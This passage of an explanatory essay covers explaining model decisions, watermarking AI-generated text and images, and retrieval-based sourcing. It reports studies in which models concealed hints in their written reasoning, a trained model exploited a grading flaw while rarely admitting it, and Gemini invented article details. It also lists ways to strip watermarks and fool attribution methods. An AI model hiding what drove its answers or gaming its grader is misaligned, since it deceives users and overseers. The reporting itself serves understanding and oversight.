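All three accounts describe the same model correctly. SHAP divides the difference between Keller's output and a reference applicant's among the features. The test of single changes shows what each change would achieve on its own. The counterfactual shows what would be enough for approval and is the only account that helps her plan. SHAP's scores also depend on the choice of reference applicant. If the bank compares her with another refused applicant, both scores are zero because the output is 0 in every row.

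The older software wouldn't determine which reason to give her either. If it checked income first, it would reject her there and never check her debts. The log would record one reason, "income", and she could spend two years getting a better job and then fail the debt check. Choosing a reason is already a problem with two written rules, and a neural network adds the problem that nobody can read the rules.

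American guidance on choosing reasons assumes a simpler kind of model, a scorecard that awards points for each factor. One method that the CFPB accepts is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| Debts | 15 | 25 | 10 |
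| Length of residence | 10 | 12 | 2 |

The lender would name income and debts. SHAP would give the same shortfalls if it used the same applicants as its reference, because a scorecard's points for one factor don't depend on the others. But Keller's income leads to a rejection only if her debts are acceptable, so the model has no separate points for income that the bank could compare.

Counterfactuals have a different weakness, which is that one decision often has many. Suppose another bank approves anyone whose income exceeds their debts by at least €15,000, and Keller's income exceeds hers by only €9,000. She could qualify by earning €6,000 more, owing €6,000 less, or doing some of each. The bank has to choose which to tell her, and might prefer one that avoids drawing attention to a questionable factor. Keller may also make the recommended change and still be refused, if the bank has trained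 a new model in the meantime.

### What the methods get wrong

With a real model, no one knows the rule in advance, so it is hard to tell which explanation to trust. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists and compared six attribution methods on four datasets covering criminal records, loan applications, news articles and images. The methods often differed on which features mattered most, in what order, and whether a feature had raised or lowered the result. When data scientists saw such differences, they often relied on personal rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they knew best.

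Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, used SHAP and a method of their own to explain a model's estimate that a patient had a 23.5% probability of diabetes. Both methods identified the patient's glucose level as the most important factor. But the patient's age of 30 raised the estimate according to SHAP and lowered it according to the new method.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues showed that more careful calculation can't fix this. For example, a model whose only input is income might give Keller a score of 40 when the average applicant gets 60. SHAP's scores must add up to the difference, so income gets −20. But earning €1,000 more could raise her score in one such model and lower it in another. Income gets −20 in both, so she can't tell from that number whether a pay rise would help.

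Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for sufficiently flexible models, including neural networks, SHAP and similar methods can fail to beat random guessing at questions like this one. SHAP may still be a decent guide to many real credit models, which behave more regularly. But the bank doesn't have to rely on SHAP, because it can run the model with a higher income and see whether the decision changes. A counterfactual found this way is correct for the change it describes, because it comes from running the model itself.

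Attribution can also be manipulated. To explain Keller's result, SHAP mixes her details with other people's, which can produce applicants who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of work experience. A dishonest lender could build a model that scores real people by gender but detects these artificial applicants and scores them by a harmless factor. Rawal and colleagues recreated this attack in ten experiments on lending and criminal justice data, against SHAP and LIME, another common method that tests altered inputs. With one exception, the methods ranked the hidden factor first in at most 5% of explanations.

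Rawal and colleagues' own method identified the hidden factor in more than 89% of explanations. It measures how well each detail about an applicant predicts decisions the model has already made, without submitting artificial applicants. This is useful to an outside auditor, but it doesn't show what the model used. If a model uses only income, and the women in the data earn less than the men, gender will help predict the model's decisions even though the model never received it. A lender that named gender as a reason would fail the American test, which requires reasons to be factors the model "actually considered or scored".

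Computing time is a further obstacle when the model is a language model. By default, SHAP runs the model about 500 extra times for each explanation, and LIME about 5,000. In an experiment with a fairly small language model that predicts the outcome of Indian court appeals, SHAP took an average of 22 minutes per explanation without specialised chips. That may be acceptable for a disputed loan but not for every applicant. The new method took about 19 minutes to set up and then less than a ten-thousandth of a second for each case.

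### When the model writes its own reasons

A bank that uses a language model has an easier option, which is to ask the model for its reasons. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The result reads like an official's letter, and people may find it much more convincing than a list of scores. But the legal question is whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what caused the output and isn't merely plausible.

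Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch. The researchers then checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the remaining cases, the models typically argued for the hinted answer as if they had worked it out from the question.

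In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on tasks where it could earn points by exploiting a flaw in the grading. It learned to exploit the flaw in over 99% of cases, but in most of the tasks it mentioned the flaw in fewer than 2% of its written explanations.

If the hint were an applicant's postcode or foreign-sounding name, the same behaviour would produce a refusal letter that cites income and debts instead of the real reason. The experiments don't show how often this happens with loans, since the hints were artificial and newer models have replaced both models tested.

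Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for the problem without planting hints, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" A model that answers yes to both contradicts itself, but it may justify each answer with a coherent argument. They found systematic contradictions of this kind in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. The same Claude model looked far worse in the study by Chen and colleagues, but the two tests measure different things, because a model can be consistent and still leave out what influenced it.

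Written reasoning is probably more reliable when a model needs it to reach the answer, as *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) argues. To solve a hard problem, the model has to write down intermediate steps and build on them, so the text is part of the calculation, but it can solve an easy problem without them and add a justification. Many loan decisions may be easy in this sense, since a model can compare an income with a debt in a single step.

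Agreement with human experts doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful to the model either. Rawal and colleagues, in their experiment on court appeals, compared each method's explanations with the passages that law students had marked as important. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their own method scored 0.77, SHAP 0.74 and LIME 0.62. They acknowledge that a higher score means closer agreement with the students, not necessarily a better explanation. A model might predict the right outcome from a passage that no lawyer would consider relevant, and a faithful explanation of that prediction would score badly.

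### Looking inside for one answer

Researchers can now check some of these explanations against the calculations inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches particular outputs. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation and drew a graph showing which features activated others. The graph describes a circuit, a group of connected features that together carry out a task.

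For a prompt about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph ran from "Dallas" to features for Texas and from there to "Austin". The researchers tested this path by replacing the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a plausible sentence about geography, because changing the supposed cause changed the answer in the expected way.

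The researchers also found that the model gave an unfaithful explanation of its own arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, it used one path to estimate the sum and another to work out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had apparently learned to calculate and to explain calculations separately.

This work is slow. Lindsey and colleagues report that a person needed several hours to understand the graph even for a prompt of a few dozen words, and they got a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Free software can now draw such graphs much faster for some small open models, but someone still has to interpret them. The newer method by Bushnaq and colleagues has so far explained only simple mechanisms in a much smaller model. A bank might have to explain thousands of loan refusals a month,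 and each loan file may run to many pages.

Even a perfect graph would not count as an explanation under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, because the court rejected detailed descriptions of every step. The bank would have to summarise it, which again means choosing what to leave out. Circuit tracing is more promising as an occasional check. An auditor could use it to test whether features for nationality influenced a refusal that the bank attributed to debts.

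### The case for simple models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, thinks trying to explain complex models is misplaced for important decisions about people. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, a bank could use the explanation instead.

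Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rudin and her colleagues found a short list of rules that was about as accurate on data from Florida. It predicts a new arrest for three groups:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences

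Anyone can see that the first rule uses sex, and can object to it. The COMPAS formula is secret, so critics have to infer from its results which factors it uses.

Rudin answers the usual objection that simple models are less accurate by arguing that the difference is often negligible for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as income and age. Rawal and colleagues' experiments happen to support this. To imitate Amazon's product rankings, they trained two large collections of decision trees and three versions of logistic regression, which is essentially a weighted sum. The tree models were right 69% of the time and the weighted sums 69% to 72%. The two tree models were equally accurate but ranked the factors differently, so we can learn little about Amazon's actual system from their explanations.

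Loan applications are mostly tables, which makes Rudin's argument strong for Keller's bank. The argument is weaker where the input is a long text, a photograph or a voice recording. A language model can read a CV better than any short list of rules can. An employer could use the model only to extract a few facts, such as years of experience, and then apply a simple rule to them. Applicants could check the facts and the rule, but not how the model extracted the facts. The decision would also ignore everything else in the CV.

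A simple model doesn't remove the need to choose between explanations, since Keller's three explanations came from a model with two rules. But the bank can avoid choosing by printing both rules in its letter, so that she can work out all three explanations herself.

### Reasons that a person can contest

Some object that the law has never required a complete account of how a person reached a decision. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?* (2019) that demands on algorithms often exceed what people could supply about themselves. A loan officer can't report what happened in her brain, and she may be mistaken about her own reasons.

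An experiment suggests that this happens easily. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked shoppers to choose the best. Shoppers preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned the pair's position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

Courts nevertheless accept an official's stated reasons, because those reasons commit the authority to claims that others can check. If the letter gives debts of €15,000 as the reason and Keller owes only €5,000, she can prove the error. If the bank approved her neighbour with the same income and debts, she can ask why. On this view, an explanation of a model's decision should give her enough to find mistakes and challenge the result, even if it omits most of the calculation.

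The comparison is fair to a point, but a model can do more damage than one biased loan officer because it may apply the same hidden preference to every applicant in the country. A model is easier to test, though, because a loan officer can't forget Keller's application and judge it afresh with a different postcode. The bank can rerun the model with that change in seconds, provided it has kept the version that made the decision and switched off any random choice of tokens.

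For a private lender, this second view fits the law better than a demand for full transparency. The EU court may accept a counterfactual, and American law requires a lender to disclose only the factors that counted. Under the French standard, an authority must explain in detail how the algorithm handled the case. A counterfactual probably wouldn't meet that standard, so Rudin's answer is safer for those decisions.

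Contestable reasons protect Keller only if somebody tests them. She can check her own income and debts, but she can't find out on her own that the model would have approved her at another address. The bank or a regulator would have to resubmit her application with only the address changed, and do the same for many other applicants.

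## Can an output be marked as machine-made?

Marking is the easiest of these demands to reconcile with a neural network, because nobody has to find anything in the weights. Suppose a chatbot wrote the bank's refusal letter to Maria Keller. The chatbot's provider can mark the letter as machine-made by adding a signal while its software produces the text, whereas explaining the refusal requires the bank to work out what the model's decision depended on. Treating the system as a pipeline works for marking, but the signal also has to survive what people do with the letter afterwards.

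### The rules in December 2026

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect that a machine generated or manipulated them. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The July amendment gave older systems until 2 December, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains, so both groups must now comply.

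The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with Article 50. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. According to Slaughter and May, the code generally requires several layers of marking because no single technique is enough. The main layers are signed metadata and an invisible watermark. A provider can also log its outputs and check suspicious text against the log. The log is an ordinary database, but the Portuguese law firm PLMJ notes that it doesn't satisfy Article 50 on its own.

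California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) applies to generative systems with more than a million monthly users. The think tank CEPA points out that the act does not cover text. China's labelling measures are broader and also place duties on the platforms where people share content.

| | EU, Article 50(2) | California, SB 942 | China, labelling measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems | 2 August 2026, after a postponement | 1 September 2025 |
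| Text | Yes | No | Yes |
| Images, audio and video | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden mark | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the file's metadata |
| Visible label | Not under this provision | Provider must offer users the option | Yes, for chatbots, image generators and similar services |
| Checking | Software must be able to detect the mark | Provider must offer a free detection tool | Platforms must check the metadata and label what they find |

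### Signed metadata

Metadata is the part of a file that describes its contents, such as the date of a photograph. The news standards body IPTC considers C2PA the only technology that fits the code's description of signed metadata. C2PA is an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and some camera makers use it too. For a generated image, it works roughly like this:

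1. The provider's software writes a statement about the image's origin, such as "made with Claude".
2. It calculates a hash of the image, a short code that would change if anyone altered even one pixel, and adds it to the statement.
3. It signs the statement with the provider's secret key and attaches the result to the file.
4. A viewer's software checks the signature with a matching public key, recalculates the hash and compares the two.

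A forger can't alter the statement or attach it to another picture without failing the last check, but removing the statement is easy. Mondaq warns that metadata can disappear when people copy, reformat or re-upload a file. Many websites shrink uploaded pictures and save them as new files, and a screenshot records only what is on the screen. A picture without C2PA data may therefore come from a camera, from a generator or from a website that discarded the data. Text pasted from a chat window has no file to carry metadata.

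### A pattern in the pixels

A watermark puts the signal into the picture itself. In a simple version, the software uses a secret key to assign +1 or −1 at random to each of a million pixels, then adds that number to the pixel's brightness. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, so nobody would notice the change.

To test a picture, the detector subtracts the average brightness from every pixel, multiplies each difference by that pixel's +1 or −1, and averages the products to get a score. In an unmarked picture, the products nearly cancel out. If brightness typically differs from the average by 50 levels, the score is usually within about 50 ÷ √1,000,000 = 0.05 of zero. In a marked picture, the score is about 1, which is twenty times 0.05.

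Cropping or resizing would shift the pixels out of line with this pattern. Google's SynthID for images therefore uses neural networks trained to add and recognise a signal that can survive such changes. OpenAI has put both SynthID and C2PA on its images since May 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.

### A secret half of the vocabulary

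Text has no equivalent of a slightly lighter pixel, because readers can see every letter. Text watermarks instead influence the choice between words that would serve about equally well. Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme that is easy to follow:

1. Before each new token, the software feeds the last few tokens and a secret key into a random number generator.
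2. It uses the result to choose part of the vocabulary, here half, as favoured.
3. It raises the model's scores for the favoured tokens and then picks the next token as usual.

The favoured half changes at every position, so no word is favoured throughout. At a strength that Kirchenbauer and colleagues call moderate, the odds of a favoured word rise about sevenfold relative to the others. If two words are equally likely and only one is favoured, its probability rises from 50% to 88%. But if the model gives "Mathematica" a 99.9% probability after "Isaac Newton's *Principia*", that probability stays at or above 99.3% even when the word isn't favoured.

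To test a text, someone with the key reconstructs the favoured half at each position and counts how many tokens belong to it. This doesn't require the model. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the formula, which for a favoured half is:

score = (favoured tokens − half of all tokens) ÷ √(all tokens ÷ 4)

- With 130 favoured tokens out of 200: (130 − 100) ÷ √50 ≈ 4.2
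- With 13 favoured tokens out of 20: (13 − 10) ÷ √5 ≈ 1.3

Favoured words make up 65% of both texts, but the longer text gives much stronger evidence of marking. An unmarked text would contain 130 or more favoured words out of 200 by chance about once in 75,000 times, and 13 or more out of 20 about once in eight. A provider can mark short texts more strongly by favouring fewer words or raising their scores further, but this lowers their quality somewhat.

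The code sets its threshold for text at 200 tokens, or about 150 words, so a brief refusal letter could fall below it. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, told Euractiv that watermarks harm quality only in very short texts.

### SynthID-Text

Google's Gemini uses a different method, SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. Anthropic chose a version of it for Claude. The method runs a tournament between possible next tokens. The software draws candidates according to the model's probabilities, and the same token can come up more than once. It then uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1. The higher score wins, with ties settled at random, and the winners go on to further rounds with new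 scores.

Suppose the model considers "overcast" and "grey" equally likely, and the tournament has one round with two candidates. Both are "overcast" a quarter of the time, both are "grey" a quarter of the time, and otherwise the scores decide:

| Score of "overcast" | Score of "grey" | Probability of "overcast" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 75% |
| 0 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |

The four cases are equally common, so "overcast" still has a 50% chance on average. But the chosen word has an average score of 0.625, compared with 0.5 for words in unmarked text. The detector looks for this difference over many words and rounds. If only one next word is possible, every candidate is the same, so the tournament can't raise the average score.

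Dathathri and colleagues tested whether the watermark affects quality, using nearly 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) reports that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference. People who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw none either. This is good evidence that the method doesn't make answers noticeably worse, but it doesn't show how often a detector recognises Gemini's text after people have edited it.

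### Length, subject and editing

OpenAI has published figures for textGrain, its text watermark, which it announced on 5 October 2026. It planned to mark eligible ChatGPT text in the EU within weeks, and business customers worldwide can switch the watermark on for some models. The figures below apply to a detector that OpenAI set to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked texts. The figures for edited text come from Fan Xiaoli (2026) in the newspaper *China Science Daily*.

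| Text | Share detected |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens on psychology | about 80% |
| 400 tokens on psychology | about 95% |
| 400 tokens in the editing test, unedited | 92% |
| The same length, with synonyms for 10% of words | 66% |
| The same length, with synonyms for 25% of words | 17% |

Detection rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics, according to OpenAI (quoted by Rijo), because a proof or formula allows less choice of words. The same applies to most computer code. Mistral announced its own text watermark on 2 December. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detecting 91% to 95% of marked texts while wrongly flagging 0.1% of others. These numbers don't show which method is better, because the methods weren't tested on the same texts with the same edits.

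Light editing does so much damage partly because each token's test depends on the tokens before it. If the vocabulary scheme uses the previous four tokens, a position keeps the signal only when that token and all four before it are unchanged. If an editor changed 10% of tokens at random, 59% of positions (0.9⁵) would keep the signal, and the score of 4.2 in the earlier example would fall to about 2.5. At 25%, only 24% of positions would keep it, and the score would fall to about 1.0.

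Removing the watermark doesn't take much skill. Scott Aaronson, who proposed an early text watermark in 2022, lists some ways to do it in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*. A user can translate the text into French and back or have another model paraphrase it. The user can also ask for an emoji between the words and then delete the emojis, which leaves the detector without the tokens on which each choice depended.

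### What a positive result means

Even a small error rate can lead to many false accusations. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which ChatGPT wrote 500. A detector that finds 95% of marked texts would flag 475 of these. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would also flag 95 of the 9,500 essays that students wrote themselves, so one in six accusations would be wrong. Brookings, an American think tank, considers a 1% rate too high for many uses, including education. At 0.1%, the detector would wrongly flag about ten essays.

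Every provider also has its own key, so Anthropic's detector can't recognise text from ChatGPT. If the university used ten providers' detectors, each with an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging an honest essay, nearly 10% of honest essays would be wrongly flagged by at least one. One criterion in a European Commission study of May 2026 is whether a single detector could work for all providers. The study describes the existing techniques as promising.

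A watermark also shows only that a model was probably involved. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that Claude marks text it has only proofread, which the Act exempts. Anthropic replies that a few corrections may be too little to detect. The vocabulary scheme supports this. If Claude changes 40 tokens of a 1,300-token essay and 26 of them are favoured, the essay has six more favoured tokens than expected and scores only about 0.3. A translation carries a full watermark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chooses every word.

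The watermark also does not show which training sources contributed to an output. If ChatGPT wrote a song in the style of Herbert Grönemeyer, the watermark would point to OpenAI's model and not to any of his lyrics. The watermark would probably be faintest in memorised text, where the source is clearest, because the model gives each next token a probability close to 1 and leaves the watermark few choices to influence.

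### Who can check the mark

The code requires providers to make detection available, according to Tech Policy Press. OpenAI launched its text detector only for approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of errors. Anthropic promised a detection service in August. With wide access, people could edit a text until the detector no longer recognised it. But under OpenAI's restriction, Keller couldn't check for herself whether ChatGPT wrote her letter.

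Checking for a watermark without the provider's key is difficult even for a specialist. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) repeatedly asked Claude to copy a sentence containing a number and then choose one of four words, such as names of fruit. If a watermark is active, the preceding digits should affect which word the model tends to choose. Ten versions of this test found no sign of a watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic describes as watermarked.

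One possible reason is that SynthID-Text stops marking words when the same few tokens occur again, so that repeated phrases don't always lead to the same word. If the software counts the user's prompt as earlier text, it treats the copied number as a repetition and doesn't mark the next word. Desyatirikov made this change on an open model with a known watermark, and the test could no longer detect the watermark.

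A redesigned test found that the number affected Fable's choices. The probability of the preferred word varied by 57 percentage points, compared with 7 and 12 for two Claude models that were then unmarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, more often for some numbers than for others, and an unmarked model from another developer showed an effect just as large. Under the rules fixed in advance, the result was inconclusive. After Anthropic began marking the two Claude models, one developed a similar pattern without any refusals, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation. A regulator that wants firm evidence would still need the key or a detector it can trust.

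### Models that anyone can run

Text watermarks usually depend on the software that picks each token. People who download open weights run that software themselves and can leave the watermark out. Researchers have trained models to imitate a watermark, so that the weights produce the pattern. A user can still weaken the pattern by training the model further.

Theoretical work suggests that no watermark can withstand every attacker. An attacker who has an unmarked model of similar quality can use it to rewrite the text. Otherwise, the attacker can make many small changes, keeping those that don't make the text worse, until too little of the watermark remains to detect. The proofs assume that the attacker can recognise good text and can produce suitable changes. They don't establish how many people will go to that trouble, and a student who pastes in a chatbot's essay unchanged leaves the watermark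 intact.

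## Can a system be built so that its sources can be named and removed?

A watermark can link a text to the company whose model wrote it, but it doesn't help Maria Keller find or delete data about herself. Finding and deleting that data is hard because training mixes all the data into one set of weights. A developer can avoid some of this mixing by keeping documents outside the weights, or by training separate parts of a model on separate data. The big chatbots already draw on outside documents when they search the web before answering.

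### How retrieval works

Suppose a user asks such a chatbot where Keller works. Retrieval typically takes four steps:

1. In advance, software cuts the documents into passages. A small neural network turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages about similar things get similar lists.
2. The software turns the question into a list as well, and finds the passages whose lists are closest to it.
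3. It numbers those passages and pastes them into the prompt, together with the question and an instruction to cite them.
4. The model writes an answer that includes some of the numbers, and the software turns each number into a link.

If each list had only two numbers, the question might be (0.9, 0.1), the staff page of Keller's firm (0.8, 0.2) and a soup recipe (0.1, 0.9). A common way to measure closeness is to multiply two lists number by number and add the products. The staff page scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 and the recipe 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so the system puts the staff page into the prompt. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and many systems also look for matching words.

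The collection of passages is an ordinary database. If Keller changes jobs, an employee can replace the passage, and the next prompt will contain the new one. If she asks the company to delete the information, the employee can erase the passage and its embedding. When a chatbot searches the live web, the company can't alter the page, but it can stop its software from fetching that page. The company can also tell her where the information came from if the software stores each passage with its address.

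The model still uses its weights to interpret the passages and to choose every word of the answer. If the company deletes every passage about Keller, the model may go on answering "Graz" because of what it learned in training. A developer can instruct the model to rely only on the documents, which makes such answers less likely but doesn't rule them out.

### Do the citations support the answer?

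The software can keep an exact record of the passages it put into the prompt. The citations are less reliable, because the model generates them the same way it generates the rest of its answer. It can write a sentence that comes from its weights and cite the second passage, even if that passage is about something else.

The largest test of this in news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to a common set of 30 questions, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They used the free versions of four assistants in late May and early June 2025.

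| Assistant | Answers with a significant sourcing problem | Answers with any significant problem |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 15% | 30% |
| Copilot | 15% | 37% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 36% |
| Gemini | 72% | 76% |
| All four | 31% | 45% |

A sourcing problem could mean that the cited page didn't contain the claim, that the answer had no sources, or that it linked to a page that didn't exist, so the figures are not the share of citations that fail. Gemini did poorly partly because 42% of its answers had no link that led to a specific article. In one case, Gemini said its answer drew on the American broadcaster NPR and then listed eleven sources, none of them from NPR. The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that look like research but don't support the text.

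The test may have made the assistants look worse than they do in ordinary use. Each question began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, and the EBU and BBC suspect this led Gemini to mention broadcasters without linking to them. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in its earlier round, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one. The companies have since replaced the models, so the current rates may be quite different.

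Even an unreliable citation is easier to check than an influence method's estimate of which training pages shaped an output, because Keller can open the link and see whether the page mentions her. Developers could also have a second program compare each sentence with the passage it cites and remove citations that don't support it. They would still have to find another source for the unsupported sentence or delete it.

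### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

Retrieval also led to the first generative AI case to reach the EU's highest court, *Like Company v Google*. Like Company runs several free, ad-funded Hungarian news portals. In July 2023 one of them reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later named the website and asked Gemini to summarize the article (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*).

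Gemini's summary said the dolphins would live in a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, measuring 25 by 15 metres, with a depth of 5 metres and a volume of 1,000 cubic metres. It also mentioned critics who feared for the dolphins and the environment. None of this was in the article. The figures also don't fit together well, since a pool with those dimensions could hold 1,875 cubic metres. Unless Gemini's software had also found another page about the plan, the model made the details up. The example shows how much a model's weights can add to an answer that names a single source.

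Like Company sued under a separate right that EU law gives press publishers to control the online use of their articles, not over the invented pool. It claimed that Google infringed this right both by training Gemini's models and through the chatbot's answers. The Hungarian court sent four questions to the EU Court of Justice, two of them about training. Commentators soon doubted that the training questions belonged in the case. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* called their connection to the facts "spurious at best", and the European Copyright Society described the reference as "factually murky".

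Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, largely agreed with them on 3 November 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), he considers the training questions hypothetical and recommends that the judges decline to answer them. Nothing indicates that Google trained Gemini's models on Like Company's articles, and he does not consider training an "online use" of a press publication. He presumes instead that the chatbot retrieved the articles to answer users. This is also technically plausible, because models seldom memorise an article from a small website.

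Whether retrieval infringes the publisher's right of reproduction depends, in his view, on two things:

- whether the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for instance by getting around a paywall
- whether the answer only reports the article's facts, or reuses its form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original

Anyone may still use the facts, because the right protects the publisher's investment in the article and gives no monopoly on the news. The publisher also has a right to control whether its article is made available to the public, but a chatbot's answers normally infringe that right only if they systematically reuse the article's expression in this way. The chatbot's provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model, or if the provider has not taken credible and effective measures against it. Rijo reports that Szpunar also rejects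 Google's argument that a publisher who puts articles online for free has implicitly agreed to let chatbots use them. The dolphin summary probably doesn't meet the test for infringement.

A chatbot does better on this test the more its wording differs from the article's. But a summary that follows the article closely is easier to check and less likely to include invented details. To satisfy both the publisher and the people in the story, a provider has to state only the article's facts, accurately and in different words.

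Szpunar thinks that training involves copying protected works but that the EU's exception for text and data mining usually permits it. He also discusses the trained model itself, but warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who were still deliberating in mid-November. If they follow his advice, they won't decide whether weights can contain copies. The Munich court accepted that they can in the case of memorised lyrics.

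### Traceable use is easier to prove

The claim Like Company made about training ran into trouble because nobody could show that its articles were in the training data. Its claim about retrieval survived because the user's question named the website and the answer purported to summarise the article. A provider's log could settle what happened, since it can record which page the software fetched, when, and how much of the text it put into the prompt. GEMA had nothing comparable in Munich and had to persuade the court to infer the contents of the weights from altered lyrics.

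The design that makes sources easiest to name therefore also produces the best evidence against the company that uses it. A developer worried only about lawsuits might prefer to train on an article rather than retrieve it. Szpunar's opinion could strengthen that preference, because he regards training as generally permitted but retrieval as permitted only under conditions. However, a company can stop retrieving a publisher's pages within minutes of a complaint, while it can't undo training as quickly. Its responsibility may depend on whether it takes effective measures of this kind.

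The same log could help work out payments. On 19 November Szpunar gave an opinion on a Belgian law that lets press publishers negotiate with online services. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), he considers that a country may require the services to give publishers the information needed to work out any payment, provided that the information is limited to what is necessary and the publishers keep it confidential. Publishers must also be able to refuse the use of their articles or allow it for free. A chatbot company could count how often it retrieved a newspaper's articles, but for articles in the training data it could offer only uncertain estimates of the kind music societies have begun to experiment with.

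However, a count of retrievals doesn't give a publisher any power to set the price. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that the *Like Company* opinion assumes publishers can bargain with a company like Google, though no competition authority has found that they can.

### Keeping protected text out of the weights

In ordinary retrieval, developers add a collection to a model that has already trained on much of the web. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) tried dividing the data before training. They trained models with 1.3 billion weights on only public-domain and permissively licensed text. They put copyrighted books, news and other legally risky text in a separate store, which the system consulted only when it was running.

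One version of SILO pasted passages into the prompt, like the chatbots above. A second version used the store to predict each next token, and it coped better with subjects that were missing from the training data. For every token in the store, the software saves the model's activations just before that token, along with the token itself. When the system has to continue "Maria Keller works in", it looks for the saved activations most similar to the current ones and checks which tokens came next. It then mixes the result with the model's own prediction:

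probability = (share given to the store × store's prediction) + (share given to the model × model's prediction)

Suppose the store gets a share of 30% and its closest matches give "Graz" a probability of 80%, while the model alone gives it 2%. The mixture is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 25%. If the operator deletes the pages about Keller and the store's prediction falls to 1%, the mixture drops to 1.7%. The operator can also see which stored sentences supplied the store's 24 percentage points. This account is exact, unlike any that influence methods can give for a normal model, but it doesn't cover the 1.4 points that came from the weights.

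Min and colleagues measured how well the system predicted text in 14 areas, including news, books, emails and clinical notes. Without the store, the models did well on subjects that their training text covered, such as law and code, and fell behind elsewhere. Public-domain news made up only 0.2 billion of the 228 billion tokens the researchers had collected. On average, the store closed 90% of the gap to Pythia, a model of similar size trained on mostly copyrighted text. A system that predicts text well may still answer questions poorly, and these models, with 1.3 billion weights, were small even for 2023.

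The store is also large. If the software saves 2,000 numbers of two bytes each for every token, a billion tokens take up 4 terabytes before compression, about a thousand times as much as the text. The system has to search all of it for each new token.

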